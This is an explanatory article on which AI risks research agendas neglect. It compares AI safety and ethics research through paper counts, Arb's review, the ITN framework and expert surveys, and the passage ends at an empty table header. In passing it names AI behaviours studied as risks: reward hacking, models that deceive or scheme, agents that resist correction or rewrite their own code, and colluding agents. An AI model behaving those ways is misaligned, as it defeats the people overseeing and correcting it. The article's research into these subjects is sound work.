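# Blind spots in AI research agendas: which risks are neglected, why, and how the gaps can be found and closed

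## What it means for a research field to neglect a risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from capable AI systems, whether from misuse, malfunction or humans losing control. A neighbouring field, AI ethics, studies the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. Researchers in both fields often complain that work is concentrated on a few subjects and that serious risks get little study as a result. This complaint takes several forms that need different kinds of evidence, and people who prove one form often go on to assert another.

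### The two fields and how their agendas form

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned part of that worry into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers didn't want. AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software that made more errors on some groups than on others and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. When researchers from the two fields look at the same bad outcome, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for the institutions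 and inequities that the system reproduces.

Researchers disagree about which work counts as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) includes only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, and interpretability means working out from a model's internal activity how it produces its outputs. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for a wider definition that covers any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including research on bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the definition because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts. Some claims of neglect also depend on it, since AI safety hardly touches racial bias under the narrow definition, while bias is a long-established part of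 the field under the wide one.

Companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits all employ people who do this work. All four contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, written to inform policymakers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its writers came from universities such as Stanford and Oxford and from nonprofits such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute and of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

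A research agenda is the set of problems that a field, company or funder treats as worth working on. No single body sets the agenda for AI research. It builds up from decisions that people make for their own reasons, and one decision constrains the next. Silva describes a chain that starts with frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers name the severe risks they track and what they will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Those choices determine which tests engineers build, and the available tests influence which research can win funding and publication.

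Choices of scope have similar effects. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit. This was a sensible reason, and they did not suggest that the omitted subjects had stopped mattering. But a policymaker who treats the report as a complete account of AI risk will still come away with a shorter list of risks than a year earlier.

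### Four claims behind one word

Saying that a field neglects a risk may mean only that few people study it. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) support a claim of this kind in *Brainrot* by searching the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to cognition and mental health, two on addiction to AI systems, and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine. A count like this can settle whether few people study a risk, though the result depends somewhat on the choice of keywords. It cannot show that the low number is a problem, since most topics have few researchers.

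A stronger claim is that few people study the risk *given how much it matters*. That requires a ranking of harms as well as a count, and people disagree about the ranking. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva answers that what counts as catastrophic depends on who is judging, and that racism against Black people has been a catastrophe for centuries. Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for a related complaint, that work on improbable extreme risks draws talent, money and attention away from harms that are already happening. Two people can therefore agree on how many papers each risk gets and still each think the other's subject gets too much attention.

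The claim that matters most to a funder, or to a student choosing a thesis, concerns the next researcher: would one more person do more good on this risk than on another? The answer can be no even for a grave problem with excellent remedies. Mass immunisation of children is among the most effective things anyone does for global health, as 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* points out, but governments and large foundations already pursue it hard, so a new donor may find better openings elsewhere. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice.)

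Lastly, the speaker may mean that nobody has recognised the risk. This is a blind spot in the strict sense, as opposed to a known gap, which researchers recognise but hardly study. The sociologist Matthias Gross similarly distinguishes known unknowns that seem worth pursuing from "nescience", a lack of knowledge so complete that people discover it only when something surprises them. Nobody can list their own current blind spots, because a risk becomes a known gap as soon as someone writes it down. The blind spots described in published papers are nearly always known gaps, or risks that one group recognises and another does not.

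### Undone science and the streetlight

Some known research gaps persist even though people are asking for them to be filled. David Hess, who studies science and social movements, developed the term "undone science" for these gaps. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, including Hess (2010), define it as research that social movements or other civil society groups think could have broad benefits but that goes unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They attribute it mostly to money. Elites set the priorities of public and private funders, and research keeps getting more expensive, so knowledge tends to grow where privileged groups have interests. They stress that this is only a tendency, because elites disagree, funders differ and some projects need no grant. Hess extends the idea in his own *Undone Science*, a book on movements that press industries to change.

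One of their four case studies follows people living beside refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana, who suspected that emissions were making them ill. Little research existed that could tell them whether they were right. Activists began sampling the air with cheap devices called buckets, which collect air for a few minutes and so can catch a pollution spike. Regulators, who wanted a broad picture, sampled for twenty-four hours every sixth day. Louisiana's legal limits were eight-hour or annual averages, so officials dismissed the bucket readings as impossible to compare with the standard. The residents wanted to know whether short spikes harmed them, which the official method could not test. The buckets still had some effect. Activists had their samples analysed by the federal laboratory method, which gave the results some standing, and in 2002 Shell Chemical started its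 own extensive monitoring in the town of Norco, although it measured long-term averages.

Undone science is not always science that ought to be done. For another of the case studies, researchers interviewed forty-one scientists at prestigious American universities about work they avoided. Some would not experiment on primates because they feared animal-rights activists. Others avoided trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, since many Americans regard any goal short of abstinence as taboo. Pressure from outside science prevented this research, and the people applying it thought they were right. Anyone who calls research undone should therefore be ready to say who wants it and who doesn't.

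Gaps in research also open when no one benefits from them. One cause is the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easiest. It is named after a joke about a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight, though he lost them in the park, because the light is better there. Doctors, for example, spent years giving heart-attack patients drugs that smoothed out irregular heartbeats, which are easy to measure. According to Discover's *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, cardiologists realised in the early 1990s that the drugs were killing about 56,000 patients a year.

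*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in the search for genes that cause disease. The study relied on data that existed for reasons unrelated to a gene's promise. Where human genes overlap with those of laboratory mice, research is cheaper and the data arrive first. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases for which the early efforts failed. A decent early find apparently keeps researchers near the existing data, while failure sends them to look elsewhere. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it. Genetics is a long way from AI safety, but the study shows that the effect is real and can occur where nobody is suppressing anything.

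### The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula

Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, have a formula for the value of one more researcher. Holden Karnofsky devised the underlying framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014. As EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets it out, the three factors are:

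- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person (or dollar)

Multiply them, and the percentages cancel to leave good done per extra person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving risk A completely would save 1,000,000 healthy years of life, and that 500 people work on it. Solving risk B completely would save 200,000 years, and 10 people work on it. For both, 1% more researchers would solve a further 0.1% of the problem. One new researcher would increase the workforce on A by 0.2% and on B by 10%.

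| | Healthy years per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more staff | % more staff per recruit | Healthy years per recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Risk B | 2,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Risk B, if 20 times harder | 2,000 | 0.005 | 10 | 100 |

The recruit does ten times as much good on B, the smaller risk, because B has a fifth of A's importance and a fiftieth of its staff. The last row shows that this result depends heavily on tractability. If B is more than ten times as hard to make progress on as A, then A is the better choice, and people usually can't estimate how hard an unstudied problem is to within a factor of ten.

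A small workforce raises the value of a recruit only if returns diminish, meaning that the first people take the best opportunities and leave less useful work for those who come later. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic. The share of the problem solved then grows as *k* × ln *N*, where *N* is the number of people working on it and *k* is a constant for how easy it is to solve. If solving the whole problem would do an amount of good *S*, one more person adds about *S* × *k* ÷ *N*, so a recruit would add twice as much if the workforce were half the size. This reasoning fails where a subject needs a critical mass of people or an expensive laboratory before anything works, and it may be right to leave such a field empty for a while. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", so that it also covers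 constant or increasing returns.

80,000 Hours warns that low spending on a problem is a good sign only if other people ignore the problem for bad reasons. It also warns that an advocate can make almost any problem look pressing by defining it narrowly, so the same definition has to be used to judge the problem's importance and to count the people working on it. In AI safety, it is easy to make this mistake by accident. For example, comparing the harm from "AI-enabled manipulation" in general with the number of people studying one kind of chatbot would make the problem look more neglected than it is.

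*Against neglectedness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the formula's algebra. It argues that the middle terms cancel, so they have no more bearing on the result than a term for the number of dragons in Westeros would, and that the formula requires division by zero for a problem nobody works on. The cancelling proves less than it seems to. Any calculation done in steps has terms that cancel, and the steps are useful if people can estimate them more easily than they can estimate the answer, which isn't true of a term for dragons. The division by zero is a real difficulty for strict blind spots, where the workforce is zero. 80,000 Hours avoids it by assuming that somebody spends at least $1 million a year on any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. That is a reasonable guess about obscure problems but doesn't help with unrecognised ones.

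### Four premises of a neglect claim

Someone who argues that researchers should move to a neglected risk has to show that the risk is serious, that it gets little attention, that research would reduce it, and that no other field already addresses it adequately. Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

A risk must be serious to count as neglected, but this condition is the easiest to overlook because having few researchers on a subject already sounds bad. On 80,000 Hours' rough scale, identifying every dangerous asteroid scores 4 for importance and curing cancer scores 12. Every two points represent a factor of ten, so curing cancer would do ten thousand times as much good. If that is anywhere near right, the small number of people looking for asteroids is not a sign of neglect. Critics who call AI-caused extinction too improbable to deserve its present funding are also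 disputing how serious the risk is, and counting papers can't settle that dispute.

The claim that a risk gets little attention can be wrong because the work on it goes on under another name. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on the safety of AI systems. The largest group deals with noisy data and outliers, and others deal with keeping learning systems within set limits or defending them against attack. Much of this work continues older engineering research on control and reliability, and a count of staff at AI safety organisations would miss it. How far it should count is debatable, since a better way of handling mislabelled data may do nothing about a system that deceives its operators. The review in turn misses some safety research, because its search stopped in November 2023 and left out the online forums where some safety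 researchers publish.

More research may do little to solve a neglected problem. According to 80,000 Hours, almost two thirds of global ill health results from ageing in some way, but only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is extremely hard. Frickel and colleagues describe a worse case, which they call undoable science. North American regulators restricted chlorinated chemicals one at a time, as evidence against each emerged, but tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of these chemicals existed, and no budget could have covered studies of them all. On this view, calls for more studies of single chemicals only helped sustain a system that could never finish its work, and critics wanted a presumption against the whole class instead. Some AI risks may be similar, and a rule or a refusal to deploy may reduce them more than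 another paper would.

The last premise is a problem for Chalkidis and Søgaard's argument. Their count of ten papers in 18,000 covers technical AI conferences, and they acknowledge that deskilling and addiction get considerable attention elsewhere in academia and in the media. Their own case for the danger draws on that work. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the people who build and test AI models hardly study these harms. That claim may still be important, because psychologists can document dependence on a chatbot, but developers are needed for some of the remedies the paper proposes, such as feedback that makes users think for themselves and models that encourage people to disengage.

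A field can also neglect a risk by wrongly assuming that a neighbouring field is handling it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe an arrangement in which safety and ethics researchers share conferences but divide the work, with safety researchers taking alignment and ethics researchers taking fairness. Problems that belong to both fields can then go unstudied.

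## What published AI safety research studies

To show that few researchers study a risk, someone must first count what researchers publish. Silva and Oduro did this in November 2026 for ten leading conferences, which in AI play much of the role that journals play in other fields. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, at four machine-learning conferences, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Their figures depend on how they defined safety, and two 2025 reviews that defined it differently seem to describe a different field.

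### How the count works

Keyword searches work badly here, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify papers by their abstracts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability (which includes explaining the decisions of narrow systems) or general machine learning. In unclear cases, the model had to choose safety or ethics, because a later step could remove wrongly included papers but couldn't recover missed ones. This produced 3,172 candidates in safety and 5,202 in ethics.

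A variant of the same model then read the candidates again, using a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of borderline cases. It rated how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro removed papers where the concern was peripheral. The model also recorded each paper's main subject, its methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned race or harm to people. The final set had 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

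For safety, they kept to the narrow definition that dominates developers' frontier safety frameworks: work that guards highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They chose it because it determines which risks make companies act. The borderline rules matter a good deal:

- Social bias in a language model goes to ethics, unless the researchers treat it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.
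- Attacks that extract private data from a language model go to safety, while methods of learning from data without exposing it go to ethics.
- Resistance to malicious inputs is safety for a language model and reliability for a narrow image classifier.
- Interpretability is safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the model is a toy.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from another family, redo samples of both steps. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper in the initial sorting 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.89. On broad subject groups they agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. The weakest label was whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. The models again agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because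 most candidates pass this test, which makes chance agreement likely.

One author then read the 131 cases where the models disagreed and agreed with the original label in 96 of them. The original labels did worst on the initial sorting, where the author agreed with only 12 of 30. The other 18 were all papers that the model should have dropped. Nobody checked for papers that both models mislabeled in the same way, and both models labeled papers from the title and abstract alone. The total of 2,182 is therefore approximate. The trend over time is more reliable, because the unfiltered candidates follow the same curve, 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher.

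### Growth since 2020

The ten conferences published 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all the papers they accepted, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the rise came after 2023. The count was 160 (1.5%) that year and 580 (4.0%) in 2024. The conferences nearly tripled in size from 2020 to 2025, so the 13-fold rise in share is a better measure of how much the focus on safety grew than the 38-fold rise in papers. Older estimates that put safety at about 2% of AI papers fit the field around 2023 but are now out of date.

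The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share of the total stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The machine-learning and language conferences published 97% of the safety papers and about two thirds of the ethics papers. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers in six years.

### Which subjects get the papers

Silva and Oduro gave each safety paper one main subject from a list of nineteen.

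| Main subject | What it covers | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model's internal activity produces its outputs | 761 | 34.9 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find weaknesses | 422 | 19.3 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 127 | 5.8 |
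| Safeguards | Filters and other defences around a model | 124 | 5.7 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to check | 113 | 5.2 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing for harmful, biased or unfair outputs | 91 | 4.2 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 37 | 1.7 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 21 | 1.0 |
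| Multi-agent safety | Harm from several AI systems interacting | 19 | 0.9 |
| Monitoring | Watching a running system for signs of trouble | 18 | 0.8 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 14 | 0.6 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | Outside checks on AI systems | 13 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could do or assist serious harm | 11 | 0.5 |
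| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting and planning for AI progress | 6 | 0.3 |
| Model organisms | Training models to misbehave in order to study them | 3 | 0.1 |
| Control | Limiting damage from a model that may be hostile | 2 | 0.1 |
| Biological risk | Help with biological weapons | 1 | under 0.1 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 1 | under 0.1 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers. Control, deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro find this surprising because the field's main public argument for its importance is the danger of catastrophe.

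The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because the table assigns each paper one main subject. Research on detecting signs of lying inside a network, or on supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, may well address loss of control, but the table lists it under its method. The figure of 28 is better read as a count of papers that test directly for the most feared dangers or plan for a hostile model. The smallest categories are also the least certain, since a few misfiled papers could triple a count of one or two.

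The rule for including interpretability papers is generous and may let in some that have little to do with danger. If all 761 are left out, the four catastrophe subjects still make up only 2% of the remaining papers, while red-teaming and alignment training together make up 58%.

The mix of topics has also changed. In 2020 more than half of safety papers were about understanding models, and by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. Red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards grew as companies released chatbots. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, but because the field grew so much, those percentages work out to six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that the subject almost disappeared, which is true of its share but not of the number of papers.

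### What safety researchers use as evidence

The second reading also recorded the methods and evidence behind each paper, and a paper could have several kinds.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6 | 2.2 |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| Human studies | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Data from participants | 1.1 | 9.8 |
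| Deployed systems | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audits | 0.4 | 4.9 |

Safety researchers nearly always measure models and hardly ever study the people who use them or the organisations that deploy them. The 0.4% for audits comes to about nine papers in six years. Ethics researchers also rely mostly on automated metrics, but they use evidence from people and deployed systems several times as often. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used a much broader definition of safety in *AI Safety for Everyone* and found only seven papers out of 383 whose main method was testing in the real world, so the scarcity of such evidence does not seem to come from Silva and Oduro's narrow definition.

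Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11.3%) mention harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. The share of safety papers that do so hardly changed as the field grew. It ranges from 2% for interpretability to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for the small category of auditing. An abstract that mentions only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk does not count. The figure is good evidence that safety researchers seldom name the people an AI system might hurt, but weak evidence of what they care about.

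Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none name Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the sorting rules put most work on bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also looked at evidence that doesn't depend on a paper's class. Across both classes, 254 papers focus on race. Only three of their abstracts describe the racial harm in safety terms, and 139 of the papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers collected.

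Some of the race-focused papers study harm caused by safety measures. They found, for example, that toxicity filters and alignment training can disadvantage speakers of African American English, but they were published as ethics research rather than safety research. This is the hardest result to explain by how safety is defined, since almost any definition would count a fault in a safety method as a safety problem. The definition of the harm and trustworthiness evaluations category explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, yet none of its 91 papers treats race as a main topic.

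### Two reviews that found a different field

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of published research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more by following references from eleven influential papers, which gave 2,783 candidates. They kept the 383 that stated a clear need for safe AI and offered something useful beyond one narrow application. Of these, 110 dealt with noise and outliers, 72 with a lack of monitoring and 66 with badly specified requirements. The smallest category, with 20 papers, was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that resist correction or rewrite their own code. Interpretability in the sense of reverse-engineering a model was the main approach in only 21 papers (5.5%), whereas Silva and Oduro put interpretability at 35%.

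Most of this difference comes from the search terms and the date of the search. Searching for "robust" returns many papers on classifiers that cope with mislabelled data, and Silva and Oduro would put nearly all of them under reliability. The search also predates the surge of work on chatbots, whereas 85% of the papers in the later count are from 2024 and 2025.

For its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the consultancy Arb Research set out to list what people who consider themselves safety researchers were doing in the year to November 2025. Its reviewers gathered preprints that mention AI safety or alignment, the output of about 120 known safety researchers, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the field's discussion. They sorted about 800 links into some 70 research agendas and, for most agendas, estimated how many people worked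 on them full time. They defined safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended effects. This definition excludes bias in current systems and, in principle, misuse, although the list includes tests of whether models know how to make biological and chemical weapons.

The reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each entry, but their sources cover subjects that barely appear in the conference count. The table below compares Silva and Oduro's papers with the combined totals for the corresponding entries in Arb's list. The categories don't match exactly, and the staff figures may count some people twice because Arb can list a person under several agendas.

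| Subject | Conference papers, 2020–2025 | Outputs Arb lists for one year | Arb's estimate of full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 20 | 60–140 |
| Dangerous capabilities, including biological | 12 | 22 | 30–120 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 24 | 20–25 |

On all three subjects, there were more preprints and posts in one year than conference papers in six. Counting only conference papers would wrongly suggest that almost nobody tests AI models for deception. Both sources contain little work on multi-agent safety, so the claim that few people study it is much better supported.

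### What such counts leave out

The two sources differ partly because Silva and Oduro covered only conferences, omitting workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They also left out the conferences' dataset and benchmark tracks, where researchers would naturally submit a new test of dangerous capabilities. Arb lists so much evaluation work that the topic has its own top-level section, whereas the four kinds of evaluation in Silva and Oduro's list make up only 6% of their safety papers. Conference papers also appear months after the work is done. Arb's papers are from 2025, and some may not reach a conference until 2026, a year Silva and Oduro excluded because several conferences had not yet published their papers.

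Preprints matter more in AI safety than in AI ethics because no peer-reviewed conference deals only with safety, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note in their 2026 paper on the divide between the fields. They could take every ethics paper from two conferences, but for safety they had to add papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their earlier collection, which brought it to 1,780. The larger collection includes concerns that rarely appear in the conference count, such as AI agents that collude, systems that repeatedly improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer.

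Companies publish much of their research in documents that aren't counted as papers. According to Arb Research, OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, run to 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work. Companies never publish some of their other work. Arb estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at the large developers, do what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its outputs. The two entries for iterative alignment list 18 outputs in total, while red-teaming has 57 outputs from a field of 100 people or more. If the estimates are even roughly right, the number of papers on a subject is a poor guide to how many people work on it, especially for subjects that companies need for their products. Arb used only public information and expects its picture of the field to be off by some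 unknown amount.

A short list of papers does not prove that a company ignores a subject. Silva and Oduro found one paper on AI welfare, although Arb lists a model welfare team at Anthropic. But people outside a company can't check or build on findings it doesn't publish, so published work is the right thing to count when judging whether the wider research community lacks knowledge of a risk.

Even among published papers, the totals depend on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of their papers to ones that Roytburg and Miller had sorted into safety and ethics for a study of co-authorship in the two fields. In their initial sorting, Silva and Oduro also put 81% of the ethics papers in ethics, but only 27% of the 1,882 safety papers in safety. They put another 31% of the safety papers in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Roytburg and Miller used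 a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and the verification of systems. Their keywords also caught papers that use the language of safety for something else, such as learning methods that are "conservative" about unfamiliar actions.

Counts of safety papers for 2025 vary widely. Silva and Oduro count 1,282, or 6.4%, while Chalkidis and Søgaard count more than 2,000, or about 12%, at a similar set of conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard include work on discrimination and hate speech, which Silva and Oduro mostly class as ethics. Silva and Oduro's ethics and safety papers together make up 12.4%, so the two counts may be closer than they look. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has a lower figure. A keyword search of six conferences found 641 papers on security and safety, up from 162 in 2019. That is about 4% of the papers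 Silva and Oduro collected from the same six conferences for 2025.

The measured growth rate also depends on the definition. The share of safety papers rose 13-fold in five years under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, but only from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025 under Chalkidis and Søgaard's broader one. Stanford HAI tracks the even broader category of responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness, privacy and explanation. Its share at the four general AI conferences was around 8% in 2025, which Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

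## Comparing research attention with expert judgements of risk

Paper counts show that few researchers publish on biological risk or on controlling hostile models. Judging how many should requires an estimate of how much harm each risk could do, or how much good more research on it would do. Two teams have recently asked experts for such estimates, one about risks and the other about areas of research. Comparing the risk ratings with the paper counts gives a rough measure of neglect, though the result depends heavily on how one assigns papers to risks.

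### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how others responded. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw the spread of everyone's ratings and the reasons others had written. Anonymity discourages people from deferring to famous colleagues, and the feedback clears up disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition.

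The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm that might occur by 2030. Saeri and colleagues described each level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

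| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
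| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The scale skips losses between $10 billion and $100 billion because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot but left the level below unchanged. They raised it because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

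| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

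"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can deceive, hack, design weapons or spread copies of themselves, whatever the cause of the resulting harm. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI for such purposes, so the two categories overlap. "Power centralization" means that AI concentrates power and resources among its owners. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems.

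Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The intervals overlap so much that the exact order of the leading risks means little.

All 272 experts also chose, from the full list, the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and power centralization second with 23.5%. Relying too much on AI came eighth, although the people who claimed expertise in it had ranked it only twentieth for severity. The panel judged users and the general public most exposed to harm, and general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for preventing it.

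### What the probabilities mean

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are averages of people's beliefs and do not come from a record of past catastrophes. They also point out that specialists in a danger often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled generalist forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, which partly explains why their estimates differ from these.

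The study counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. That makes the 12.8% for false information less surprising, but experts seem to have applied the threshold differently. One argued that online scams had already passed the catastrophic level, but put that level at $20 billion, a fifth of the study's figure. Another asked whether to count all the harm from an unfair AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. According to its results dashboard, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" the risk. Either reading fits that wording, but counting all the harm gives larger numbers for old problems such as fraud and inequality.

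Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring an overall chance of catastrophe from the probabilities for separate risks, because the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but the experts never estimated that figure.

The top level has no upper limit, so human extinction and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophic. If extinction is vastly worse, the study understates the risks that could cause it. Much of the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers is about how much worse it is, and using this scale assumes an answer.

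The scale works worst for AI welfare, the question of how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten areas of harm includes harm to an AI system, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and experts disagreed about whether the question concerned harm to AI systems or to humans. One expected trouble from people who wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. Another was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounts to nothing, but thought that if it is real, it might cause far more suffering than all factory farming. An average over five levels can't represent that view. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and caution that its low ratings don't show that experts think it unimportant. The ratings are therefore not evidence that one conference paper on AI welfare in six years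 is enough.

### Rating research instead of risks

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists about research directly. They invited 515 people, mainly authors of key papers, to rate 105 areas of technical work on the reliability and security of AI. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied. Each chose the areas they knew and said, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), how far they agreed with two statements:

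- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions.

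| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
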